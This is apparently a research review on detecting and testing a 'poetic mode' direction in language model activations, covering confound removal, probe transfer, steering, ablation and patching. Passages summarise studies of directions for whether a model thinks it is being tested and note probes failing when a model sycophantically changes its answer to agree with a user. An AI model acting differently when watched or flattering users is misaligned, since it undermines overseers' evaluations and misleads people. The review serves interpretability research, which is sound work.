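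He and colleagues propose measuring the effect of the unwanted property separately within each group and removing only those effects. In the example, line breaks add (0, 6) to both poems and prose, so their method would remove the second number and leave the mode intact. They tested it on chest X-rays, in which 88% of patients with a chest tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. Erasing the tube in the ordinary way made the collapsed lung harder to detect, and the new method recovered most of the loss.

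Like the crossed design, the new method needs texts in all four cells. It also fails if layout and mode interact. In the earlier example, where the model recognises poems more readily when they are set in lines, line breaks add (2, 6) to a poem and (0, 6) to prose. Removing both effects would remove everything in the two-dimensional space, including the mode.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) describes another variant, which erases the unwanted property while preserving the covariance between activations and the wanted label. For poetry, that would preserve the difference of means between poems and prose exactly. In the example with shares of 90% and 10%, recomputing the poetic direction after the erasure would therefore give (2, 4.8) again, with line breaks still included. Holstege and colleagues also proved that a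 new linear classifier, trained without penalising large weights, makes the same predictions after their method as after LEACE.

Erasing only the average effect of line breaks would leave other traces of layout, such as much of Claude 3.5 Haiku's six-dimensional representation of the number of characters in a line.

Erasure is least suited to vocabulary. Let **c** be the list of word counts for a text, and suppose that some weighted sum of them, **g** · **c** plus a constant, equals 1 for every poem and 0 for every prose passage. Then

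Cov(**a**, poem) = Cov(**a**, **c**) **g**.

If word counts perfectly predicted whether a text is a poem or prose, erasing every direction that covaries with them would make the average activations of poems and prose equal, whether or not the model has a poetic mode. Real word counts are slightly less than perfect predictors, so a small difference might remain, but it would come from the few texts whose words are misleading. It is better to collect more such texts, or to keep the words identical and change only the label.

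## Is it one direction, and does it hold across poems and prompts?

A contrast set that controls for layout, rhyme and vocabulary still gives only one estimate of a direction, from one sample of texts and one way of posing the contrast. Before calling it *the* poetic direction, a researcher has to show that estimates from other texts, prompts and kinds of poem point roughly the same way. That one dimension should also capture most of the contrast that several dimensions could capture.

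### More texts or more prompts?

Disagreement between samples of texts is the easiest kind to fix. Suppose that the activation of each poem minus that of its matched prose is a constant vector **v** plus independent noise, and let S be the total variance of the noise divided by the squared length of **v**. If we compute two directions, each from *n* different pairs, their cosine will be about

1 / (1 + S/*n*).

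With S = 10, this is 0.5 for 10 pairs, 0.91 for 100 and 0.98 for 500. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports similar figures for 36 real datasets. For most of them, a direction from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the direction from 500, and 150 pairs were enough for 0.95. (The smaller samples came from the same 500 pairs, so the agreement is slightly inflated.)

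Changing the prompt changes the estimated direction, and using more texts can't remove the difference. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed directions in a chat version of LLaMA-2 7B with seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they contained an instruction, five examples or the answer itself. With a few hundred samples, repeated estimates from one type of prompt had cosine similarities above 0.99. Estimates from different types of prompt had similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, even when they used the same samples.

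### Six framings crossed with six others

Noël studied this problem most thoroughly, using the contrast between tests and ordinary use. Noël wrote six framings that present a prompt as a test, such as a trial monitored by supervisors, and six that present it as ordinary use, such as a private chat. For each of the 36 pairs of test and ordinary-use framings, Noël computed the difference of means over identical tasks in ten open models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters.

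Directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Using only the last token instead of averaging over the whole prompt gave similar cosines, 0.98 and 0.35.

We can see where the disagreement comes from by splitting each direction into parts:

**d**ᵢⱼ = **c** + **e**ᵢ + **f**ⱼ + remainder

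Here **c** is common to all 36 directions, **e**ᵢ belongs to the *i*th test framing and **f**ⱼ to the *j*th ordinary framing. Noël found that the common part accounted for 27.3% of the variance, the test framing for 39.9% and the ordinary framing for 31.5%.

If the parts are at right angles, the cosines can be calculated from these shares. Two directions with only the test framing in common should have a cosine of about 0.67 (27.3% + 39.9%). The cosine should be 0.59 if they have only the ordinary framing in common, and 0.27 if they have neither. Each direction has the same test framing as five others, the same ordinary framing as another five, and neither in common with the remaining 25. The average cosine should therefore be 0.375, which matches the measured average.

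A direction from one pair of framings has a cosine of √0.273, or 0.52, with the common part, no matter how many tasks the researcher uses. Averaging all 36 directions divides the variance of the other two parts by six and raises the cosine to 0.83. A poetry experiment should therefore pair each of several ways of calling a text a poem with each of several ways of calling it something else.

The common part may reflect vocabulary shared by framings that describe tests, rather than the concept of being tested. The rest isn't all error, since a model might well represent a private chat differently from a half-finished job for a client. It could also represent "this is a nursery rhyme" differently from "this is an experimental poem".

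### What a single score is made of

The framing also affects the score researchers report. In the work Noël examined, this score was the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer, and researchers had used it to study whether larger models are more aware of being tested. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and was positive for 21 pairs of framings and negative for 15. Changing only the ordinary framing could move the correlation from −0.82 to +0.94. Two published studies had found opposite trends, and both of their correlations are within this range.

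The trends mostly reappeared when Noël recomputed them on separate halves of the scoring prompts, although a correlation across only four models could be noise. They depended on the framing rather than on which prompts were in the set.

A variance decomposition asks how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. The model itself accounted for 0.8%. Much more came from the interaction between model and framing, meaning that different framings ranked the models differently. The reliability of a comparison between models is then

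M / (M + F/*k* + T/*n* + R/(*kn*)),

where M is the variance between models, F is the variance from the interaction of model and framing, T is the variance from the interaction of model and test items, and R is what remains. The researcher uses *k* pairs of framings and *n* sets of items. A reliability of 1 would mean that the scores differ only because the models do.

F was 13.4 times as large as T. With one pair of framings and one set of items, the reliability was 0.018. Adding items could raise it to only 0.021, because it leaves F/*k* unchanged, but adding framings could raise it to 0.54. Noël estimates that reaching the conventional standard of 0.80 would take about nine pairs of framings, if models differ as much as the published scores suggest.

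Scores also depended on details that papers often leave out. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure, all consistent with one published description. They differed in which layers counted, whether blank tokens were dropped, whether long prompts were cut short and how the file encoded line endings. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance in scores, more than any other single source. A file conversion that changed the line endings once reversed the sign of a main result. An experiment on verse would be especially vulnerable to this problem, because line breaks are part of what it studies.

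The main percentages come from four models in one family. Two other families showed the same pattern less strongly, with the choice of model accounting for 3.2% and 13.1% of the variance. Noël also wrote the framings for this purpose, and a more uniform set would have produced less disagreement.

The study examines the estimate of the direction, and Noël says explicitly that it doesn't test whether models represent being tested. A model could have a direction for being tested even if no single pair of framings estimates it well.

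### The shared and conflicting parts of a style

A poetic direction might also combine several aspects of style. Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, computed separate directions for tone, vocabulary, syntax, structure, perspective and figurative language. They had Llama 3.2 3B rewrite a sample of an author's writing to reverse one aspect at a time, for example by making figurative language literal. To get the direction for that aspect, they subtracted the average activation over four such rewrites from the activation on the author's text.

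Averaged over 15 authors, the directions for any two aspects had a clearly positive cosine. After the researchers removed the first principal component, 60% of the pairs had a negative cosine, including those pairing structure or perspective with syntax or vocabulary. The directions kept 63% of their original length on average, so the shared component was a large part of them but far from all. Tone and vocabulary kept only 36% and 37%, while figurative language, structure and perspective each kept at least 82%. Figurative language, the aspect closest to poetry, therefore lay mostly outside the shared component.

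The shared component may reflect the difference between human and Llama writing rather than authorship. In every comparison, the author wrote one side and Llama wrote the other, so this difference would appear in all the directions. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the component may partly reflect the model that wrote the variants. Models seem to have a fairly consistent direction for distinguishing human from machine-written text. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) found that probes for machine-written text had moderately similar weights even across different benchmarks.

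Arithmetic alone produces some of the conflict. If we subtract the average of six vectors from each of them, the remainders add up to zero, and if they are equally long, their average cosine is −0.2. Removing the first component of vectors that all point roughly the same way has nearly the same effect, so it is not surprising that 60% of the pairs have negative cosines. The rewrites were also imprecise. A judge model found that figurative language changed the most in only about half of the rewrites meant to change it.

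The steering results are better evidence that the remainders matter. Steering with the shared component alone scored 0.267 for similarity to the author's style. Adding the combined remainders raised the score to 0.339, and subtracting them lowered it to 0.153. Steering with the remainders alone gave a negative score. A direction for one author's style therefore seems to need both parts, and the same could be true of a direction for poetry.

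### A transfer table for poems

To find out whether a direction holds across kinds of poem, we can compute one from each form and test it on all the others. The forms should include some with little in common, such as sonnets, haiku, free verse and prose poems. Here is what the AUROCs might look like, with invented numbers:

| Direction computed from | Sonnets | Haiku | Free verse | Prose poems |
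|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnets | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Haiku | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Free verse | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Prose poems | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

The diagonal shows how well each direction works on new poems of its own form. In this example, the direction from prose poems works fairly well on verse, but the directions from sonnets and haiku barely work on prose poems. This would suggest that the sonnet and haiku directions depend on something prose poems lack, such as line breaks, despite the attempt to control for them. An AUROC well below 0.5 would mean that the direction separates the texts the wrong way round.

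Each form needs its own matched prose. If we compared all four forms with the same prose passages, we would subtract the same average each time, which could make the four directions similar even if the forms had nothing in common. For example, if the five averages (four forms and the prose) were equally far from a common centre in orthogonal directions, any two of the four differences would have a cosine of 0.5.

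In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that the cosines between them were typically between 0.4 and 0.6. Ten of the 11 directions used the same pool of ordinary requests for comparison, which alone might explain cosines of that size. They also found sparse autoencoder features that recur across the categories, which is separate evidence for a common core.

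The most thorough tests of transfer are for truth, and researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from them. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct on seven sets of questions. The probes transferred well between sets of general-knowledge questions but poorly between those sets and mathematics or biology. Most cosines between the probes were below 0.5. "Orthogonal" is a strong word for this, since 0.5 is about 30 standard deviations above chance in their main model, which has 3,584 dimensions. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports lower cosines for correctness directions in five models, none above 0.31.

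In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But these probes scored about 0.55, barely better than guessing, when the model had changed its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, and Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions exist alongside specific ones.

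A probe trained on several forms of poetry together can succeed even if they share no general direction. If four forms have four unrelated directions, the sum of those directions has a cosine of 0.5 with each, which can be enough to recognise all four. Azizian and colleagues found that adding separate probes for each task worked about as well as training one probe on all the tasks, but performance fell substantially when they left the target task out of training. A researcher looking for a general poetic direction should therefore compute it from all the forms but one and test it on the remaining form.

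### Across languages

The same table can have languages as its rows and columns. Sentiment directions can be almost identical across languages. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports cosines of at least 0.94 between a multilingual direction and those for single languages, including Javanese.

Figurative language depends more on the particular language. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, computed directions for metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm in up to six languages, then used each to steer four models in the other languages. The models continued plain image captions without being asked for figurative language. Steering raised the average share of outputs with the intended figure of speech from 12.1% to 20.4%. The share rose significantly in 233 of the 408 combinations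 and fell significantly in six. Metaphor increased the most.

Transfer between languages was sometimes one-sided, so a table that reported it only one way would be misleading. In Qwen3 8B, directions from Bengali raised the rate in other languages by 18.9 percentage points, but directions from other languages lowered the rate in Bengali by 0.6 points.

Liu and colleagues also replaced each language's direction with the average from the other languages, which worked at least as well as the original. The part of the original direction that this average didn't capture worked worse. All the literal examples were image captions, so the shared direction could partly represent "not a caption". But in a check on two models, the method still worked on average when the literal sentences came from the same sources as the figurative ones. Languages may therefore partly share a direction for metaphor,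 but they might not share one for metre or rhyme, which depend on sound.

### Why transfer can be good when the cosine is low

In Ying and colleagues' table, the probe for definitional truths scored 0.99 on empirical truths, although its ordinary cosine with the probe for empirical truths was close to zero. This can happen in two ways.

The first is that the groups are very far apart. Suppose that poems of a certain form differ from prose by D standard deviations along their own direction, and that the noise is the same in every direction. A direction with a cosine of *r* to that one then has

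AUROC = Φ(*r*D/√2),

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a normally distributed number is less than *x* standard deviations above its mean. With D = 6 and *r* = 0.4, the AUROC is 0.95. A direction that shares only a little with the right one can therefore still separate the texts well.

The second way, unlike the first, can explain a cosine near zero. Activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, and a probe's weights on the low-variance directions have almost no effect on its output. Take two probes with weights **w**₁ = (1, 3, 0) and **w**₂ = (1, 0, 3), whose cosine is 0.1. If the first number in the activations has a standard deviation of 10 and the other two have standard deviations of 0.1, both outputs depend mostly on the first number and are almost the same.

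Ying and colleagues therefore weight the cosine by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations:

cos_Σ(**w**₁, **w**₂) = **w**₁ · Σ**w**₂ / √((**w**₁ · Σ**w**₁)(**w**₂ · Σ**w**₂))

In the example, cos_Σ is 0.999 if the three numbers are uncorrelated. Across their datasets, cos_Σ explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is less surprising given that cos_Σ is the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the test texts. Unlike the ordinary cosine, it stays the same under any invertible change of coordinates. It is the better measure for comparing poetry probes, although two probes that both detect line breaks would also have highly correlated outputs.

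### How many dimensions does it take?

One test is to count how many dimensions are needed to match a probe that uses the whole activation. This is informative only if the dimensions come from data not used to train the probe, because a linear probe for a yes-or-no property computes a single weighted sum, so the direction of its own weights always matches it exactly.

For poetry, we could compute directions from every form except haiku, find their principal components, and fit a haiku probe that can use only the first *k* of these. We would then increase *k* until the probe does about as well on new haiku as one that uses the whole activation. If *k* = 1 works whichever form we leave out, a single direction is enough to detect poetry across the forms. Azizian and colleagues ran a test like this for truth, allowing each probe to use any combination of the directions from the six other tasks.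 These probes still did worse than ordinary ones, so the other tasks' directions did not contain everything needed for the target task.

Ghosh and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, found a more nearly one-dimensional case. They studied nouns that can be concrete or figurative, such as "window" in "a window of opportunity". In the later layers of four models, a single direction for concreteness detected figurative language about as well as a classifier using the full activation. However, they prompted the models to rate the word's concreteness from 1 to 5, and read the activation just before the answer. Preparing to give a rating on a scale may well cause the activations to fall along a line, and it isn't clear that this would also happen when a model is simply reading a poem.

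Another approach is to find a direction, remove it from the activations and train a new probe on what is left. Ying and colleagues did this repeatedly and found at least five directions, all at right angles to each other, that each separated true from false statements well across their datasets. This doesn't mean that truth has five dimensions, because a logistic regression probe usually doesn't point exactly along the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements. Removing the probe's direction therefore leaves some of that difference for the next probe to find. LEACE would remove all of it in one step.

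### One direction, several, or a curve?

With only two groups of texts there is only one difference of means, so an experiment needs several forms to distinguish these possibilities. These are the patterns to expect, provided that each form has enough texts and all the directions come from the same layer:

| Structure | Cosines between forms | Direction tested on a form left out | Dimensions needed |
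|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | High for every pair | Nearly as good as the form's own direction | One |
| Related directions | Moderate for most pairs | Useful, but worse than the form's own direction | One for the shared part, plus more for each form |
| Curved set | High for similar forms, low for distant ones | Good for forms in the middle, worse at the ends | At least two |

The principal components make the first two rows more precise. If four directions of length one all have a cosine of *c* with each other, the first component accounts for (1 + 3*c*)/4 of their total squared length. This is 96% for *c* = 0.95, 55% for *c* = 0.4, and 25% for unrelated directions (*c* = 0).

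A curve is harder to identify, because mixtures of two ordinary directions can look the same. Suppose the directions for prose poems, free verse, ballads and sonnets fan out in a plane, each 30 degrees from the next. Neighbours then have a cosine of 0.87, and the two ends are at right angles. The four forms would give the same fan if they combined two directions, say one for imagery and one for rhyme, in different proportions.

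To tell two independent directions from a curve, we need texts that combine the two properties in new ways, such as prose with neither and ballads with an unusual amount of both. If there are two independent directions, the activations for these texts should fill in the plane. If the model uses a curve, they should stay close to it, and few real activations should lie at the midpoint between two distant forms. Steering in a straight line could then push the model into states that no text produces, so *Curveball Steering* (2026) proposes following a curved path instead.

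## Does the model use the direction?

A direction can be stable across poems and prompts without affecting what the model writes, and some rhyme information seems to be readable from the activations but unused. To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers change activations along it while the model runs and see what happens to the output.

### Adding, removing and swapping

Let **a** be an activation and **u** a direction of length one. Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

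**a** → **a** + α**u**

The projection onto **u** rises by α, or falls if α is negative. If this makes the model write verse when the prompt contains no request for it, the direction is sufficient to produce verse, at least for those prompts.

Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction:

**a** → **a** − (**a** · **u**)**u**

For **a** = (3, 4, 12) and **u** = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the projection is 5, so ablation subtracts (3, 4, 0) and leaves (0, 0, 12). If a model can no longer write a poem on request after ablation, but still writes good prose, the direction is necessary for writing poems.

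Ablation sets the projection to zero, which isn't always neutral. If projections average 6 for poems and 2 for prose, zero is typical of neither. It may be better to set the projection to the prose average *m* by subtracting (**a** · **u** − *m*)**u** from **a** instead.

Activation patching takes the new value from another run of the model. For example, a researcher could run the same passage once labelled as a poem and once as a news report, then copy activations from one run into the other at the same layer and token. To test one direction, the researcher copies only the part along **u**:

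**a**(news) → **a**(news) + [(**a**(poem) − **a**(news)) · **u**]**u**

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains how the two ways of copying differ. Copying from the poem run into the news run tests whether the direction is sufficient, and copying from the news run into the poem run tests whether it is necessary. In the paper's example, the words "Nobel" and "Peace" affect the output through an attention head and then a neuron. Corrupting the words, the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour, so all three are necessary. Restoring the neuron alone is sufficient to repair it, because the neuron comes last.

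Sufficiency is easiest to show close to the output, where it is also the weakest evidence that the model has a poetic mode. In the last layer, adding the output vector for the line-break token will make the model break lines whether or not it has such a mode.

### When removing a direction changes nothing

Suppose a model continues in verse whenever its activations have a projection above 1 onto either of two directions, and poems have a projection of 3 onto both. If we ablate one direction, the projection onto the other is still 3, so the model still writes verse. Each direction therefore looks unnecessary when tested alone, although ablating both would stop the verse.

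Results from Ying and colleagues on truth and from Danilov and colleagues on single features suggest that real models may well have such spare copies. A model can also restore information that an experimenter ablates at one token, because attention can copy it from earlier tokens and later layers can recompute it from the line breaks in the prompt. Ablating the direction at every layer and token makes this harder, but doesn't remove information stored along other directions.

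Ablation can also wrongly suggest that the model uses **u** for poetry, since a badly damaged model will stop writing poems too. A random direction is a weak control for this damage, because activations are nearly orthogonal to it and ablating it removes almost nothing. A fairer comparison would ablate directions along which activations vary about as much as they do along **u**.

### How reliable is steering?

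Early work on steering mostly reported average effects. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect on individual inputs in two chat models, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits and behaviours. For each question, they measured how far the model favoured the answer that showed the trait as they increased the steering strength α, then fitted a line to the results. The slope of that line is the question's steerability.

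On several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half of the questions, meaning that steering had the opposite of the intended effect on those questions. A mean slope can hide this, since a mean of 0.5 could come from 75% of questions with a slope of 1 and 25% with a slope of −1. An experiment on poetry should therefore report how many prompts led to less poetic output after steering, as well as the average change. Slopes also depended on whether the answer showing the trait was labelled A or B, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when they computed the vectors.

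Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. A judge model gave each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept (*c*), following the instruction (*i*) and being fluent (*f*). The overall score was the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*),

which is zero if any of the three is zero. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2.

| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering score (0 to 2) |
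|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not applicable |

The difference of means and the linear probe detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means scored more than twice as high on steering. This fits the earlier distinction between displacements and readouts. Word counts detected the concepts almost as well, so many of these concepts may have been closer to vocabulary than to a mode.

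Prompting worked far better than steering, but the models may still use the directions. A prompt can change many directions at many layers, and developers train chat models to follow prompts. Poor steering may also come from a bad choice of vector or strength. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected autoencoder features by matching them to the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts, and tuned the strength for each feature. On several of the site's forums, the features steered about as well as a common form of fine-tuning had in the original benchmark, though not as well as prompting.

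Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found a simple measure that predicts when steering will work. For a difference of means **v** between poems and prose, it would be

signal-to-noise ratio = ‖**v**‖² / (total variance of the poems + total variance of the prose).

Across six models and 38 multiple-choice datasets, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability. The correlation was still 0.74 after controlling for either the layer or the dataset. In artificial activations with a known direction, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated direction and the true one.

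This is useful, but a high ratio doesn't mean the vector represents the right concept. In the artificial data, everything except the target was unrelated to the labels, so it added only noise. In a collection where only the poems have line breaks, the line breaks would make **v** longer and probably raise the ratio, while turning **v** away from the poetic mode. Bhattarai and Alhanai also didn't test whether steering made free writing less fluent.

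*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that a measure of a direction's alignment with the model's output predicted how far steering with a difference of means could shift the model's predictions, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. The paper argues that some concepts are present in the activations but can't be steered this way. A failed steering experiment is therefore weak evidence that a model has no poetic mode.

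### Two nearly orthogonal vectors for the same style

Successful steering with one vector doesn't show that it is the only vector that works. Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, tried to make Qwen3-4B write scientific abstracts in a particular author's style. They computed one set of vectors by subtracting the average activation on the model's own abstracts from the average on the author's abstracts for the same papers. They produced the other set by training a network to predict a vector from three of the author's abstracts, rewarding it when the steered model gave the author's real abstract a higher probability.

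At the three middle layers compared, the average cosines between the two sets of vectors were −0.03, −0.05 and −0.04, about what unrelated vectors would have. Yet a classifier attributed 34.5% of the 203 abstracts to the right author with the first set and 35.0% with the second, a difference of one abstract.

For comparison, random guessing would pick the right author 0.5% of the time, and the classifier attributed 53.2% of real abstracts correctly. But it also correctly attributed 31.0% of the abstracts that the model wrote with no information about the author's style. Authors tend to return to the same topics, so content alone accounted for most of the classifier's success.

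Steering therefore added only 3.5 and 4.0 percentage points, or seven and eight abstracts. The two sets of vectors worked about equally well partly because neither had much effect. On 328 authors that the network had not seen in training, the gains were 3.3 and 5.5 points, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Popp and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the learned vectors were specific to each author, so the vectors might simply make the model write more like a human.

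They conclude that at least two unrelated directions can support the same style. But two orthogonal vectors can have the same effect even if later layers read only one direction. Suppose those layers measure style with the readout **w** = (1, 1). Adding either of the orthogonal vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) to an activation raises the reading by 1. So if two orthogonal vectors both produce verse, the model might have two poetic mechanisms, or one that both vectors activate.

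### Vectors to compare with the poetic one

The effects of adding a poetic vector mean little on their own. The researcher should compare them with the effects of other vectors of the same length, added at the same layer and tokens.

| Comparison vector | How to compute it | What it would mean if it worked equally well |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Draw a direction at random, many times | Any push of this size makes the output more poetic |
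| Layout | Prose cut into lines minus the same prose as a paragraph | The poetic vector may mainly add line breaks |
| Poetic vocabulary | Prose with words such as "o'er" and "silver" minus the same prose in plain words | The poetic vector may mainly change the diction |
| Away from the Assistant | Average over many roles minus the default Assistant | The effect may be general theatricality |

The last row is there because Lu and colleagues got poetic prose by steering away from the default persona.

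The experiment should cover a range of strengths, including negative ones. If the model uses the direction, small positive values of α should make the output slightly more poetic, and negative values should make requested poems less poetic. An effect that appears only at very high strengths could be a side effect of damage. Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering made every method worse at following instructions. They chose the strength on half of the test instructions and scored it on the other half, so that a lucky choice of α would not inflate the result.

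Damage to a model can also look like poetry, since a model stuck on one phrase could seem to be writing a refrain. When Popp and colleagues fine-tuned the model, it imitated the authors much better (49.8%), but a judge preferred its abstracts to the real ones only 38.1% of the time, compared with 97.9% for the original model. They found frequent repetitions in the text. In a poetry experiment, fluency ratings would help to catch this kind of damage. So would unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic and factual questions with one-word answers, because a poetic mode shouldn't make a model worse at them.

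### Scoring one device at a time

Researchers usually score steered text by having another model rate how strongly it expresses the concept. This is risky for poetry because the model may rate anything with short lines as a poem, as Fish's students did with a list of surnames. The layout vector could then get nearly the same score as a true poetic vector.

Judge models make other mistakes. Jørgensen and Hansen found several texts that matched the target topic, sometimes exactly, yet the AxBench judge scored them as not mentioning it at all. The 97.9% preference for the original model's abstracts over human ones is also hard to trust, and Popp and colleagues attribute such high rates to judges' bias toward machine-written text.

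It is safer to score each poetic device separately, with a method that the other devices can't influence:

- **Line breaks:** a fixed rule can count them, for example as the share of lines that end before 60 characters. The rule should ignore lists, headings and the last line of a paragraph.
- **Rhyme:** a pronouncing dictionary gives the sounds of each word. Two words rhyme if their sounds match from the last stressed vowel onwards. "Ten" rhymes with one common pronunciation of "again" but not with the other, so the program should accept any pronunciation listed. It should not count a word as rhyming with itself.
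- **Imagery:** people rate it after a script has removed the line breaks and the capitals that mark line starts. They should see steered, unsteered and control texts in random order, without knowing which is which.

Some line endings rhyme by chance. Shuffling the endings among different texts and recounting the rhymes gives the chance rate. If the output is a paragraph, the program can compare the ends of clauses instead. A dictionary will miss half-rhymes and invented words, but it will miss them in the control texts too.

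Each score also needs reference points like those of Popp and colleagues. Unsteered answers to the same prompts show how much imagery comes from the topic alone, since almost any text about the sea will contain some. Real poems show how high the score can reasonably go.

Scoring layout, rhyme and imagery separately can distinguish outcomes that a single score would merge. If a vector produces short lines without adding rhyme or imagery, it has changed the layout. If it adds rhyme and imagery even when the prompt demands a single paragraph, layout can't explain the effect. A vector that adds rhyme to one prompt and imagery to another, depending on what suits the request, would look most like a mode.

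### Activations that no text produces

Even a vector that passes these tests might produce poetry through a mechanism that the model never uses on real text. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a small example, here with poems and prose in place of their two classes. Two poems have the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and two prose passages have (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The next layer has three units, and the model writes verse if any of them is active. For an activation (*a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃, *a*₄), the conditions are:

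- Unit 1: 0.75*a*₁ + 0.25*a*₂ + 0.5*a*₄ > 0.5
- Unit 2: *a*₂ > 0.5
- Unit 3: *a*₁ + *a*₂ > *a*₃ + *a*₄

The first poem activates unit 1 and the second activates unit 2. The prose passages activate nothing, and none of the four texts activates unit 3.

The difference of means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first prose passage gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which activates only unit 3. The model now writes verse, but through a unit that no poem activates, so the experiment doesn't show how it normally writes verse.

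Adding less of the vector can help. Adding half of it to the first passage activates no units. Adding half to the second gives (0.25, 0.25, 1, 0.75), which activates unit 1, as the first poem does. In this example, halving the vector removes the misleading success and keeps the real one. In a real model, a natural limit for α is the difference between the average projections of poems and prose. If these averages are 6 and 2, adding 4 to a prose activation gives it a projection typical of poems, while adding 40 probably gives it a projection that no text produces.

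The same vector can also become too strong if a researcher adds it at many layers, because the additions accumulate in the residual stream. Each vector in Popp and colleagues' first set was about a third as long as the activations it changed. On validation data, the classifier recognised the author 36.0% of the time when the researchers added the vectors at three layers, but only 2.5% of the time when they added them at all 36, far below what content alone would give.

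Patching from a natural run is another safeguard, because the model computed the new activation itself. But copying a whole activation also copies the topic, the layout and everything else it contains. Copying only the part along **u** is more specific, but can again create an unnatural combination. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with activations that fill a circle of radius *r*. Taking the first coordinate from the point (*r*, 0) and the second from (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which lies outside the circle, about 1.41*r* from its centre.

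Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied how often interventions succeed through the wrong mechanism. They tested four models with up to 7 billion parameters on simple grammatical choices, such as "he" or "she". After each successful intervention, they forced the activations of neurons in later layers back into the range they have when the model gives the same answer without intervention, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared.

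Unnatural neuron activity was decisive in at most 0.8% of the successes of standard methods. The figure was zero for whole-activation patching and at most 0.2% for adding a difference of means, even though Liu and Chen multiplied some of the vectors by as much as five. This is reassuring, but the check misses most cases where only the combination of neuron values is unusual. When Liu and Chen planted hidden mechanisms in the models, it caught 80% to 94% of the successes that depended on a neuron leaving its normal range, but at most 2.6% of those where every neuron stayed within its range.

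Checking that a steered activation looks natural is not enough either. On the "he" or "she" task, steered activations that worked through a planted mechanism tended to be closer to natural activations than those that worked through the ordinary one.

Vectors trained to change the output deserve more suspicion than a difference of means. When Liu and Chen trained directions on models with easily detectable planted mechanisms, 81% to 100% of the successes on that task depended mainly on those mechanisms. Popp and colleagues trained their second set of vectors in a broadly similar way. Those vectors are nearly orthogonal to the first set, possibly because training found a way to change the output that the model doesn't normally use, but nobody has tested this.

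## What have experiments on rhyme and verse found?

Rhyme is a good way to test whether a model uses the information in its activations. It is easy to score, and the first line of a couplet sets the sound that must end the second, several words before the model generates that ending. A model could wait until the end of the second line to find a word that both rhymes and makes sense, or it could choose a rhyme early and write the line towards it. In a 2025 study, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic called these strategies improvisation and planning.

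### A rabbit at the line break

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model, was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The paper used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to break down the computation of the model's layers into learned features. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break after "grab it", before the model had written any of the second line.

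Suppressing the "rabbit" features led the model to write lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the change affected the middle of the line as well as its end. Suppressing both candidate words and injecting a feature for "green" from another poem changed the last word only when it was done at the line break. Over 25 poems, injecting a planned word made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

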